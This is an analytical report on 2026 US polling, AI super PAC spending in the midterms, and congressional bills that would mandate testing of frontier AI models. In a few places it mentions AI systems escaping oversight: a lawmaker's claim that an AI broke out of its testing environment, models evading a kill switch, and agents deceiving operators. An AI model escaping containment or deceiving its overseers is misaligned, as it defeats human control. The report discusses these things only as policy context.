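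People's views also depend on where the data center would go. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. If voters mainly objected to dangerous AI models, opposition shouldn't rise by 25 points when the data center is closer, because a model that could help someone attack a hospital's computers would be equally dangerous wherever its developer trained it. The 40% who oppose data centers nationally are more likely to object to AI itself, though many of them may be concerned about other people's water and electricity.

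Party differences also suggest that people didn't oppose data centers mainly because they wanted AI tested. In CBS's exit poll, Democrats were 25 points more likely than Republicans to oppose a local data center. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 72% of each party supported its testing bill. If a desire for testing were the main reason for opposing data centers, the two party gaps should be more similar. This is weak evidence, though, because Trump's defense of data centers may have widened the gap in the CBS poll.

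#### Distrust as a possible link

Distrust is the motive most clearly connected to testing, since people who don't trust AI companies have good reason to want someone else to check their models. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said politicians not listening had affected their vote, compared with 23% who mentioned the data centers. Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said at the webinar Mills describes that voters felt the world was speeding up and slipping out of their control, and that they weren't angry about any one thing AI had done. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, connected the anger to years of distrust of social media companies, and said AI executives' warnings about jobs and other risks had made people more anxious.

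Cygnal's poll contains the most direct post-election evidence that voters want AI companies controlled. Although AI came last among the things that drove their votes, people put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug makers when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on. However, Cygnal asked only which industries to target, not whether there should be a crackdown at all. Voters may also have understood "crack down" differently, as requiring safety tests, raising taxes or ending cheap electricity for data centers.

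No published poll seems to show whether people who oppose data centers are more likely than others to support AI testing. About 71% of likely voters support a testing bill, so about 71% of data center opponents would support it even if the two opinions were unrelated. To show a link, a pollster would need to compare opponents with people who don't mind data centers. If, for example, 80% of opponents and 45% of the others supported testing, supporters of a testing mandate would have good reason to recruit at zoning meetings.

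In March 2026, Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* predicted that AI would become a major issue in the election and that local resistance to data centers might grow into a national movement. By November the resistance was national, but people still opposed data centers largely for the reasons the article had described, the environment and the cost of energy. The article had also urged organizers to broaden the cause beyond data centers, but exit polls suggest they had made little progress.

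The researchers from Massachusetts argue that the backlash gives Democrats an electoral reason to put AI regulation on their agenda in the new Congress. The backlash gives them a stronger reason to regulate data centers. Climate Power has asked the new majority to require technology companies to pay for the power and grid infrastructure they need and run new data centers on clean energy, and to give communities a say over projects. None of these measures involves testing AI models.

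## What did the races fought with AI money show?

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The results are poor evidence of whether voters want AI models tested. In the most expensive race, a Democratic primary in New York, the winner and the candidate the industry's super PAC attacked both campaigned on AI safety. In the closest general-election races, most Republicans backed by AI money lost, whether it came from supporters or opponents of stricter rules. Most of the ads also did not mention AI.

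### The two main networks

Leading the Future, the larger network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and national AI rules that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to News Times (2026). The same article reports $100 million tied to a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI. That sum probably includes the gifts from Andreessen and Horowitz. By April the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

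Brockman withdrew an offer to give a second $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). OpenAI and its rivals say they are independent of the political groups.

Public First, the other network, wants stronger safeguards and started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, according to campaign finance records cited in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic has also given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on the condition that the money not be spent on elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because Anthropic's money can pay for the nonprofit's other work, which frees up money from other donors for campaigns.

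"Stronger safeguards" could mean a testing mandate or only a requirement to publish a safety plan, so a vote for a candidate backed by Public First is not necessarily a vote for mandatory tests.

Each network has one arm for each party, and smaller groups also took part. Guardrails Alliance, which draws on tech workers and favors regulation, raised $11.7 million. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, backed Republicans in several Senate races. More than $20 million, mostly from Meta and Google, also went to state-level races, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

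The industry's critics were well funded, and the industry did not clearly outspend them. Curi reports that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the elections by mid-October. Two weeks later, Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, put direct spending by pro-AI groups at just over $29 million. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first includes individuals' donations and the second leaves out nonprofits that don't disclose their donors.

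By late June, AI-focused super PACs had already spent $43.3 million on congressional races, according to OpenSecrets figures in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). That is more than half of the final $79 million, although the two totals come from different organizations. Nearly half of what the two networks spent in the primaries went to one House district.

### The primary in New York's 12th district

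Alex Bores is a member of the New York State Assembly and a co-author of the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. In 2026 he sought the Democratic nomination for Congress in New York's 12th district. Public First spent about $15 million to help him, while Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to oppose him. On June 23 he finished second to Micah Lasher.

Sledge's analysis gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for the two networks, which is 42% of the $50.7 million they spent in all the primaries. If 100,000 people had voted, that would have been $213 per voter.

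Leading the Future wanted Bores to lose, and he did. But Public First, which supported him, spent almost twice as much as his opponents, so the race is weak evidence that industry money decided the result. The vote count doesn't show whether Public First's help kept him from losing by more, the attacks worked better than the praise, or Democrats in the district preferred Lasher for reasons unrelated to AI.

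Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who cared only about that issue had two acceptable candidates. Bores's defeat therefore doesn't show that the district rejected AI regulation. The result isn't strong evidence of support for regulation either, because no prominent candidate opposed it. A race between Bores and a candidate who wanted to keep testing voluntary would have been far more informative.

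Unless Leading the Future's ads attacked Bores over his AI law, his loss would not be evidence that the law hurt him. KION described an early pair of the network's ads, which supported a Texas Republican and targeted a New York candidate, as part of the national dispute over AI rules. Even an ad that criticized state AI laws would have told voters little about safety tests. A Democrat could want every frontier model tested and still think Congress, rather than New York, should write the rules.

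People who favored regulation saw some benefit in the loss. Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI," according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026). The day after the primary, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) argued that the industry's groups had made AI more visible to voters, and that candidates who favored safety rules were "far from silenced." The ads may have raised the issue's profile in the 12th district, where they would have been hard to avoid. It is doubtful that they did so nationally, because Gallup's monthly question showed no corresponding rise.

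Sledge suggested that the New York primary affected the industry by pushing the super PACs to withdraw from public view. He thought this might make the race the main story of AI money in the midterms. Campaign finance observers told him the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. If Leading the Future aimed to warn other politicians, it may also have believed it had done so and didn't need to spend $8 million in every district.

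### What AI-funded ads told voters

An online ad for Ben McAdams, a Democrat running for Congress in Utah, said he "fought back against MAGA." An ad for Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, called him a "MAGA warrior." AI super PACs paid for both. Leading the Future's Democratic arm, Think Big, ran the McAdams ad, and its Republican arm, American Mission, was a major backer of Gober. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) took both examples from an analysis of more than 300 online video ad campaigns.

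The ads contradict each other about Donald Trump, but they make sense as a way to win allies in both parties. In each, the network told loyal partisans what they wanted to hear about a candidate it liked for other reasons. An earlier ad for Gober called him a "Trump conservative" and did not mention AI directly.

American Mission spent about $747,000 on Gober through late February, nearly half of all the advertising on his behalf in the primary, according to the Texas Tribune. Voters could therefore have gotten much of their information about him from an AI-funded group without learning that AI had anything to do with the race. Many of the candidates the super PACs backed signaled their support for AI on their websites, but far fewer people read a campaign's website than see its ads.

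Since most of these ads didn't mention AI, ads about testing must have been a small minority. One exception was in the Kansas Senate race, where Alliance for a Better Future bought an ad that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it for their own benefit. The ad was meant to help Roger Marshall, who lost. One loss is weak evidence, and the ad was more about who would control AI than about whether anyone should test it.

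The silence is some evidence of what campaign professionals believed. Leading the Future could afford to test many messages, and it chose to appeal to party loyalty rather than argue for light regulation, presumably because that argument was unpopular. But Public First had enough money to run a national advertising campaign centered on safety tests, and it didn't, which suggests that it didn't see them as a powerful way to win votes either.

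#### Candidates' own ads

Candidates were more willing to talk about technology. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) found what it called tech accountability messages in 136 races for Congress or governor between July 1 and October 30, including 86% of Senate toss-ups and all toss-up races for governor. Democratic campaigns used them far more than Republican ones, by 125 to 28. The group, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, argues that this shows a winning message, because campaigns poll and test their ads before paying to run them.

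That argument is reasonable for Big Tech, but it can't easily be extended to AI testing. The researchers searched for phrases such as "data center," "big tech," "surveillance" and "kids online," so they would have missed an ad demanding safety tests for AI models unless it also mentioned one of those subjects. The most common themes in the ads they found were the cost of living and corruption in Washington. Some candidates warned about AI's dangers, and others linked AI to denials of health care coverage.

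The researchers probably missed many ads, because their monitoring service doesn't cover every station or record streaming television. They estimated spending at about $60 million, much less than the $234 million that Climate Power said Democrats spent on ads mentioning data centers. A more complete count would include more ads about technology, but the ones about electricity bills still wouldn't count as ads about testing.

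Some ads attacked candidates for being backed by AI money. Democrats in North Carolina's 1st district criticized the Republican candidate, Laurie Buckhout, for the support she had received from an AI super PAC. Voters can learn from an attack like this that a candidate has backers in the AI industry without learning what either candidate would require of the industry. The attack could work just as well against a candidate whose position on testing was popular.

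### Safe seats and competitive ones

Leading the Future spent cautiously in the general election. By October 26 it had spent $7.4 million on general-election races, and its network still had $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Intercept's analysis. Its general-election spending ended at about $10 million, mostly in safe seats. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

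Spending on a candidate who is going to win anyway can be rational, because the candidate may be grateful and the group can advertise a high success rate. Molly White, a technology writer who runs the spending tracker Tech Influence Watch, calls this a "back the winners" strategy. In *Election results*, she classifies races by election forecasters' ratings. She counts toss-ups and races that lean toward one party as competitive, while a rating of "likely" or "solid" means that one side is a clear favorite.

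Backing favorites raises a super PAC's win rate. This is clearest for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for the AI networks. Its spokesman said it backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its money went to candidates who lost.

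Representative Ritchie Torres of New York was a safe choice for pro-AI groups. He was the only Democrat to receive more than $1 million from them, according to Rouhandeh, and he won a seat that forecasters rated solidly Democratic. His November win adds to the groups' record but is not evidence of how his voters see AI. The money may have helped him in his primary, where an incumbent in such a district faces most of his risk.

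#### South Carolina

Leading the Future spent heavily on one competitive race, for the Senate in South Carolina. Super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million to support the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. White's total is lower, at nearly $4.1 million, and includes the money spent on Graham's primary runoff. Graham lost to the Democratic candidate, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

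Graham's Senate race is the strongest case for the view that AI money had become a burden. She ran about 10 points behind the Republican candidate for governor (Gioino, 2026, *In Democrats’ second Senate flip of the night*). A national swing toward the Democrats can't easily explain that gap, because both Republicans faced the same voters on the same day. Something about Graham, her opponent or the Senate race itself must have mattered.

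AI is one possible explanation, but Trump had also picked Graham for the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, and held three rallies for her. Voters could have objected to her succeeding her brother, to Trump's involvement or to her lack of a record of her own, and the Republican running for governor may have been unusually popular. The nickname also tied her more to data centers than to AI models. Rouhandeh thought she had attracted so much money because the industry was desperate to keep allies, not because she was an outstanding champion of AI.

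Before the election, Shaunna Thomas, the executive director of Guardrails Alliance, told Axios that the cycle would show whether candidates who took industry money and opposed real regulation lost, and whether people clearly understood this as a central factor. Graham lost, but a poll asking South Carolina voters to explain their choice in their own words could show whether they saw this as a central factor better than any count of wins and losses.

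#### Separating AI money from crypto money

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, calculated the day after the election that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of this was crypto money. More than $64 million, about 86% of the losing total, went to the Ohio Senate race, where crypto groups tried to stop Sherrod Brown.

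AI groups had spent money in nine of White's twelve races. The table leaves out the crypto spending.

| Race | AI-focused group | Amount | Position | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | $4.1 million | For Graham (R) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $1 million | For Rogers (R) | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $810,000 | For Collins (R) | Lost |
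| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $171,000 | For Hinson (R) | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $81,000 | For Marshall (R) | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First | $960,000, in the primary | For Marques (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future | $509,000, in the primary | For Buckhout (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Guardrails Alliance | $612,000 | Against Buckhout (R) | Won |
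| Colorado 8th | Public First | $600,000 | Against Evans (R) | Won |
| Colorado 8th | You Can Push Back | $977,000, in the primary | For Rutinel (D) | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First | $263,000, in the primary | For Ricketts (R) | Won |

These results look good for supporters of AI regulation when sorted by the groups' views on it. Leading the Future lost both of its races, while Public First and Guardrails Alliance won three of their four. You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by a crypto billionaire but focused mainly on AI regulation, also backed a winner.

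The candidates' party explains more of the results. AI groups supported eight Republicans in these races, and seven lost. The groups won every race in which they supported a Democrat or opposed a Republican. Public First's only loss was with Rhett Marques, a Republican running in a district that the state had redrawn to favor his party. Public First's support for AI safeguards evidently didn't prevent his defeat.

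### What win rates leave out

The Democrats' victory was large enough to produce this pattern even if AI had no effect on votes, because any group that spent heavily on Republicans in close races would have done badly. According to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026), Democrats took at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, and won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) called it by some measures the party's best result since Watergate, and said that AI had not decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

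Pro-AI groups were more exposed than their critics to a bad year for Republicans. Rouhandeh found that they had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, while AI-skeptic groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. In a Republican landslide, the same spending could have made the pro-AI groups look unbeatable.

Bloomberg reported in November that 10 of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed had won, or 59%. Whether that is a good record depends on how likely they were to win without its support. If all 17 races had been coin tosses and the group had no effect, 10 or more of its candidates would still have won about 31% of the time. If 12 of the candidates had been safe incumbents, 10 wins would be a very poor result.

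Tomorrow Together, a smaller group that backs candidates who support regulating AI and data centers, did better still. Its candidates won all six races in which it spent money, according to *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks write for the Center for AI Safety, which has an interest in showing that such candidates do well, but they caution that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear. A group that picked six strong Democrats in 2026 could have had the same record without mentioning AI.

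A fairer test would compare similar candidates, but Leading the Future spent too little in competitive races for anyone to do this properly for 2026. Suppose 20 Republicans ran in toss-up House districts, Leading the Future backed 10 of them, and 8 of those 10 lost. If 8 of the other 10 also lost, the money and the association with AI probably made little difference. If only 4 of the others lost, AI money might have hurt the candidates who received it, although the network might also have chosen candidates who were already likely to lose.

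Even a good comparison of this kind would measure the effect of the groups' money, not the effect of a candidate's position. If an AI super PAC's ad about immigration wins a Republican 2,000 votes, the group's donors may get a friendly member of Congress, but those voters have not expressed an opinion about AI. To learn about support for testing from an election, researchers would need races in which the candidates disagreed about testing and voters learned this from the ads.

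#### How the networks explained the results

Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." That fairly describes Leading the Future's results, but as an explanation it leaves out the Democratic swing and the seven candidates on Public First's side who lost.

Leading the Future had described its purpose differently in October, saying that an AI law would need 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about AI's safety and benefits should be building a broad coalition. By then it had supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans. Backing candidates in safe seats served that aim as well as padding its record, since a member who wins by 30 points has the same vote in Congress as one who wins by 300 ballots. The network can still count on some goodwill in both parties.

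It is harder to argue that the money frightened anyone in November. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's super PACs less after South Carolina. That may well happen even though no one can tell from the race why Graham lost, because politicians have to interpret an election long before researchers can.

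## What has happened to testing bills in Congress?

No AI testing mandate seems to have reached a floor vote in either chamber by early December 2026. By then, members of Congress had introduced at least five proposals that would require developers to have their most capable models tested, three of them in quick succession after the midterm elections. The table lists these five and three others that are often discussed with them.

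| Proposal | Main backers | Would it require testing? | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Yes, in an Energy Department program | Senate committee |
| FRONTIER Act, July version (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Partly: companies assess their own models and outsiders check their precautions | House committee |
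| Senate leadership bill | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | In dispute | Private negotiations |
| House "kill switch" bill | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | No | Introduced |
| Cantwell framework | Cantwell (D) | Yes, by the government and outside groups | Principles without bill text |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Yes, by government evaluators | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Yes, by independent organizations | Introduced |
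| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Trahan (D) | Yes, by independent organizations | Announced |

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938 on September 29, 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee the same day. As of June 2026, Senate records listed no further action.

The bill would make testing mandatory, since a company would have to take part before it could release a model. The duty would start when a company took steps to begin training a large enough model, so it would also cover models the company never released. On request, the company would have to hand over its code, its training data and the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. Under the U.S. Senate text, testers would also have to match or exceed the "jailbreaking" they expected in the real world, meaning the tricks people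 use to get past a model's safeguards.

The minimum fine for refusing is $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, which is about 7% of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion a year. A rich company might pay that to keep its secrets, but paying would not make the release legal.

The Energy Secretary could propose replacing the threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations that determines which models the program covers, perhaps because smaller models had become dangerous, but the change would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill would also have the program draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and might alter itself to escape their control. It lists nationalization as one option.

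The idea has spread to at least one other bill, a long draft from Sen. Blackburn's office on children's online safety and AI companions. The draft includes a title on testing whose section headings match those of S. 2938.

#### The 99–1 vote

The Senate's best-known vote on AI concerned state laws and came three months before Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill. The Senate had rewritten the House's ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as a condition on federal broadband money. On July 1, 2025, senators voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

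The margin overstates how many senators opposed preemption. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, offered the amendment after backing out of a compromise with Ted Cruz of Texas. Cruz, who had championed the moratorium in the Senate, then voted with her to remove it. The vote also did not show where senators stood on testing, since a senator could want states to be free to write AI laws and still oppose a federal testing program.

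### The FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that revived preemption, this time alongside federal safety rules. The draft would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years while leaving states free to regulate how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake." His group was already running ads in Massachusetts that urged Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

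On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part about frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. One of them, the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Another, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and said Congress needed a bill like this one that could become law. Both statements appear in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

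The July bill would place more duties on bigger developers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, anyone who trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks by the time it was released. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year. Developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether their precautions were good enough.

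These outsiders would do more than the auditors in the White House's September accord, but they would not quite be testing models. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the auditor report each year on whether a developer has substantially complied with its own framework. The verification organization would go further and judge whether the framework itself was adequate. It would have access to the company's staff and systems and would report at least every six months. Neither duty is tied to the release of a particular model. The company would assess each new model itself, subject to minimum requirements from the Commerce Department, and publish the results with sensitive parts blacked out.

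S. 2938 is stronger on testing than the July FRONTIER Act, but weaker on what happens after a bad result. Suppose a company finishes a model that is very good at finding flaws in the software that runs power plants. Under S. 2938, the Energy Department would test the model, in secret if necessary, and tell the company what it found. The company could release the model anyway, as long as it had cooperated. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would run its own assessment, and the verification organization might not examine its safeguards until months after the release. If the organization found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then order the company to stop using the model.

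The Secretary's provisional orders would expire after 45 days and final orders after 90, and renewing one would require a new finding. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. But precautions would count as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweighed that risk, so a developer could argue that a very useful model should pass despite some real chance of disaster. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, described the proposal as "a visibility bill at heart" with strong enforcement powers attached, which seems about right.

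The first independent assessment might come a year and a half after the bill became law, or later. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the biggest developers could wait up to a year after the department licensed the first suitable organization before hiring one.

The July bill would preempt less state law than the June draft. It would bar states from adding their own duties for developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. Trahan's summary mentions no time limit, though in September Roll Call still described the preemption as lasting three years. In early September the bill was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it had no sponsors beyond the original six.

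### Testing without a law

While these bills waited in committee, the administration was already reviewing models by agreement with their developers. OpenAI, for example, planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it began with a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called this "bad news." On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, which recounts the episode, concluded that government approval for releasing frontier models had become a formal practice.

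That goes a little too far, because OpenAI could legally have refused. But a company that does a lot of business with the government, or that expects to need a favor from the White House, may not feel free to refuse. For such a company, the main difference between this system and a mandate is that outsiders can't see the rules. The White House did invite the companies to review its unpublished safety framework in early August, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026).

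Hawley used these reviews as an argument for his bill. He told Roll Call in September that he was glad the administration was doing some testing informally, and that he wanted "a little more process around it" so that everyone would know it would continue.

### September 2026

After AI company employees went public with their warnings in early September, members of both parties hurried to promote AI bills, including some that had been in committee for months. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on S. 2938. Subramanyam and the South Carolina Republican Russell Fry were founding a caucus for small AI businesses, and the caucus planned to start work on a federal framework. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill he had written with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran to require a "kill switch," a way for a person to shut an AI system down. Solender reports that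 Lieu also privately asked Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House.

A kill switch is not a test, because a company could install one without finding out what its model can do or whether the model would try to get around the switch. But the Lieu–Moran bill would also give the Department of Homeland Security new power to order shutdowns, so it would go further than voluntary testing in that respect. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, quotes Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, as saying "Brakes are the reason cars go fast" in support of the bill.

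#### The talks in the Senate

Nobody outside the talks had seen the proposal with the most powerful backers. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was negotiating it with Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. It built on a bill about AI innovation and accountability that Thune and Klobuchar had gotten through committee in the previous Congress.

Reuters described the terms on September 11, citing two Senate aides and two other people who knew about the talks (summarized in Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also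 override state AI laws.

The negotiators had not settled who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. That requirement would make the bill a mandate. If companies ran the tests themselves, the bill would be closer to the July FRONTIER Act, though a power to block releases would give the government a good reason to ask for the results.

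Thune told reporters on September 15 that the bill was the "right approach," but he would have to see whether it gained any support. His deputy, John Barrasso, didn't see a solution ready for a vote. Cruz was considering a committee session to amend and vote on an AI bill, but he had already canceled one before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. He now said the question was whether the two parties could agree. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their weekly policy lunch that day.

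#### Trump, Johnson and the recess

On September 14, President Trump dismissed the danger as a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. The government does have some power, because laws against fraud and hacking apply to these companies, but those laws don't require them to test their models before release.

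The next day Speaker Johnson said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." He added that if they wanted to slow down, they should do so without the government telling them to. He argued that a moratorium on developing AI would make the United States lose its lead over China. But neither S. 2938 nor the FRONTIER Act contained a moratorium. The closest provision was the Commerce Secretary's power under the FRONTIER Act to suspend a particular model for a limited time.

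Tillis, a Republican, disagreed with Trump and rejected the word "hoax," but he too thought regulation should start with the industry. In his view, the industry would work out its own rules and the penalties for breaking them, and Congress could then write some of those rules into law.

Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing about AI. But some Democrats disliked that the bill would preempt state laws, and Trahan said on September 15 that the bill should "just be the start."

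Some House Democrats called on Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). He did not, and the House left for about six weeks without voting on any AI bill, including the eleven that Saxena counted for the news site Broadband Breakfast.

On September 16, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate to pass his kill switch bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that passes a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Under the bill, companies would control the switch, not the government. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that he didn't know whether anyone would object. He also said that passing a broader AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably in the lame duck session too, the weeks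 between the election and the new Congress.

A week later, on September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled the most drastic bill of the month. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Testing was not the bill's purpose, but the ban might lead to a great deal of it, because enforcement would presumably require some way to tell when a model was approaching superintelligence.

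At the end of the month, Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House and announced the accord on independent audits. The companies also promised controls to monitor their models' abilities and behavior, and a board committee to review progress. Duball reports that Trump said he preferred self-policing partly because it was very hard for an outsider to "get into these models." Johnson said that the ideas in an earlier report from a House task force on AI had been "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology, and that consensus was hard to reach. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a start.

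### Two drafts in October

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, was not part of Thune's talks. On October 7 she published six principles of her own, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Under these principles, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency, would write safety standards for frontier models. Government and outside testers would examine the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers met the standards.

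One of Cantwell's committee aides said government experts might check whether a model could help design a biological or nuclear weapon, because that takes national security expertise. The aide said an outside group might be better at checking whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from a test environment.

Continuous testing would cover the changes developers make to their models after release and the new uses people find for them, which a rule that applies only before release would miss. Cantwell's framework went well beyond what she had supported a few months earlier in 2026, when she co-sponsored S. 3952, a bill by Indiana Republican Todd Young that would have had the government develop voluntary testing standards. But the framework was not a bill, and it left penalties for later discussions.

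Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill confidentially in Congress when Politico published it on October 16. The Next Web reported, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft provided for outside evaluators but would not have required them to have a license. The government would have had to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. The July FRONTIER Act would instead have let the Commerce Secretary issue an order first and defend it afterward.

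Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws. The company said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. A company's leaked proposal has no formal standing until a member of Congress introduces it, and this one's sponsors and final terms were not settled in October.

### After the election

Democrats take control of Congress in January, but three stronger bills appeared while the old Congress was still in session. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 as part of what his press release, reprinted by Targeted News Service, calls "a major AI safety package." The same week, Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft, meaning they expected to change it before introducing it. Trahan had also revised the FRONTIER Act.

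These proposals would treat the company with the power plant model quite differently than the earlier proposals would. The MONITOR Act would make it get a license first, and the SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test the model before even the company's own employees could use it. The SAFE AI Act would also make the developer liable if the model later did something unintended that harmed other people.

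According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI, the federal testing body, limit how quickly a company's models gain new abilities and require people to keep a meaningful role in overseeing the work. CAISI could then in effect ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to come into force. If such a law had passed the day OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was approved in July 2026, routine testing would have begun in January 2028.

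None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, a sharp change from the summer. But Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's Republican co-author, was not formally on the revised version, which left Maloy as the only Republican behind any of the three. Trahan said she was still talking with Obernolte.

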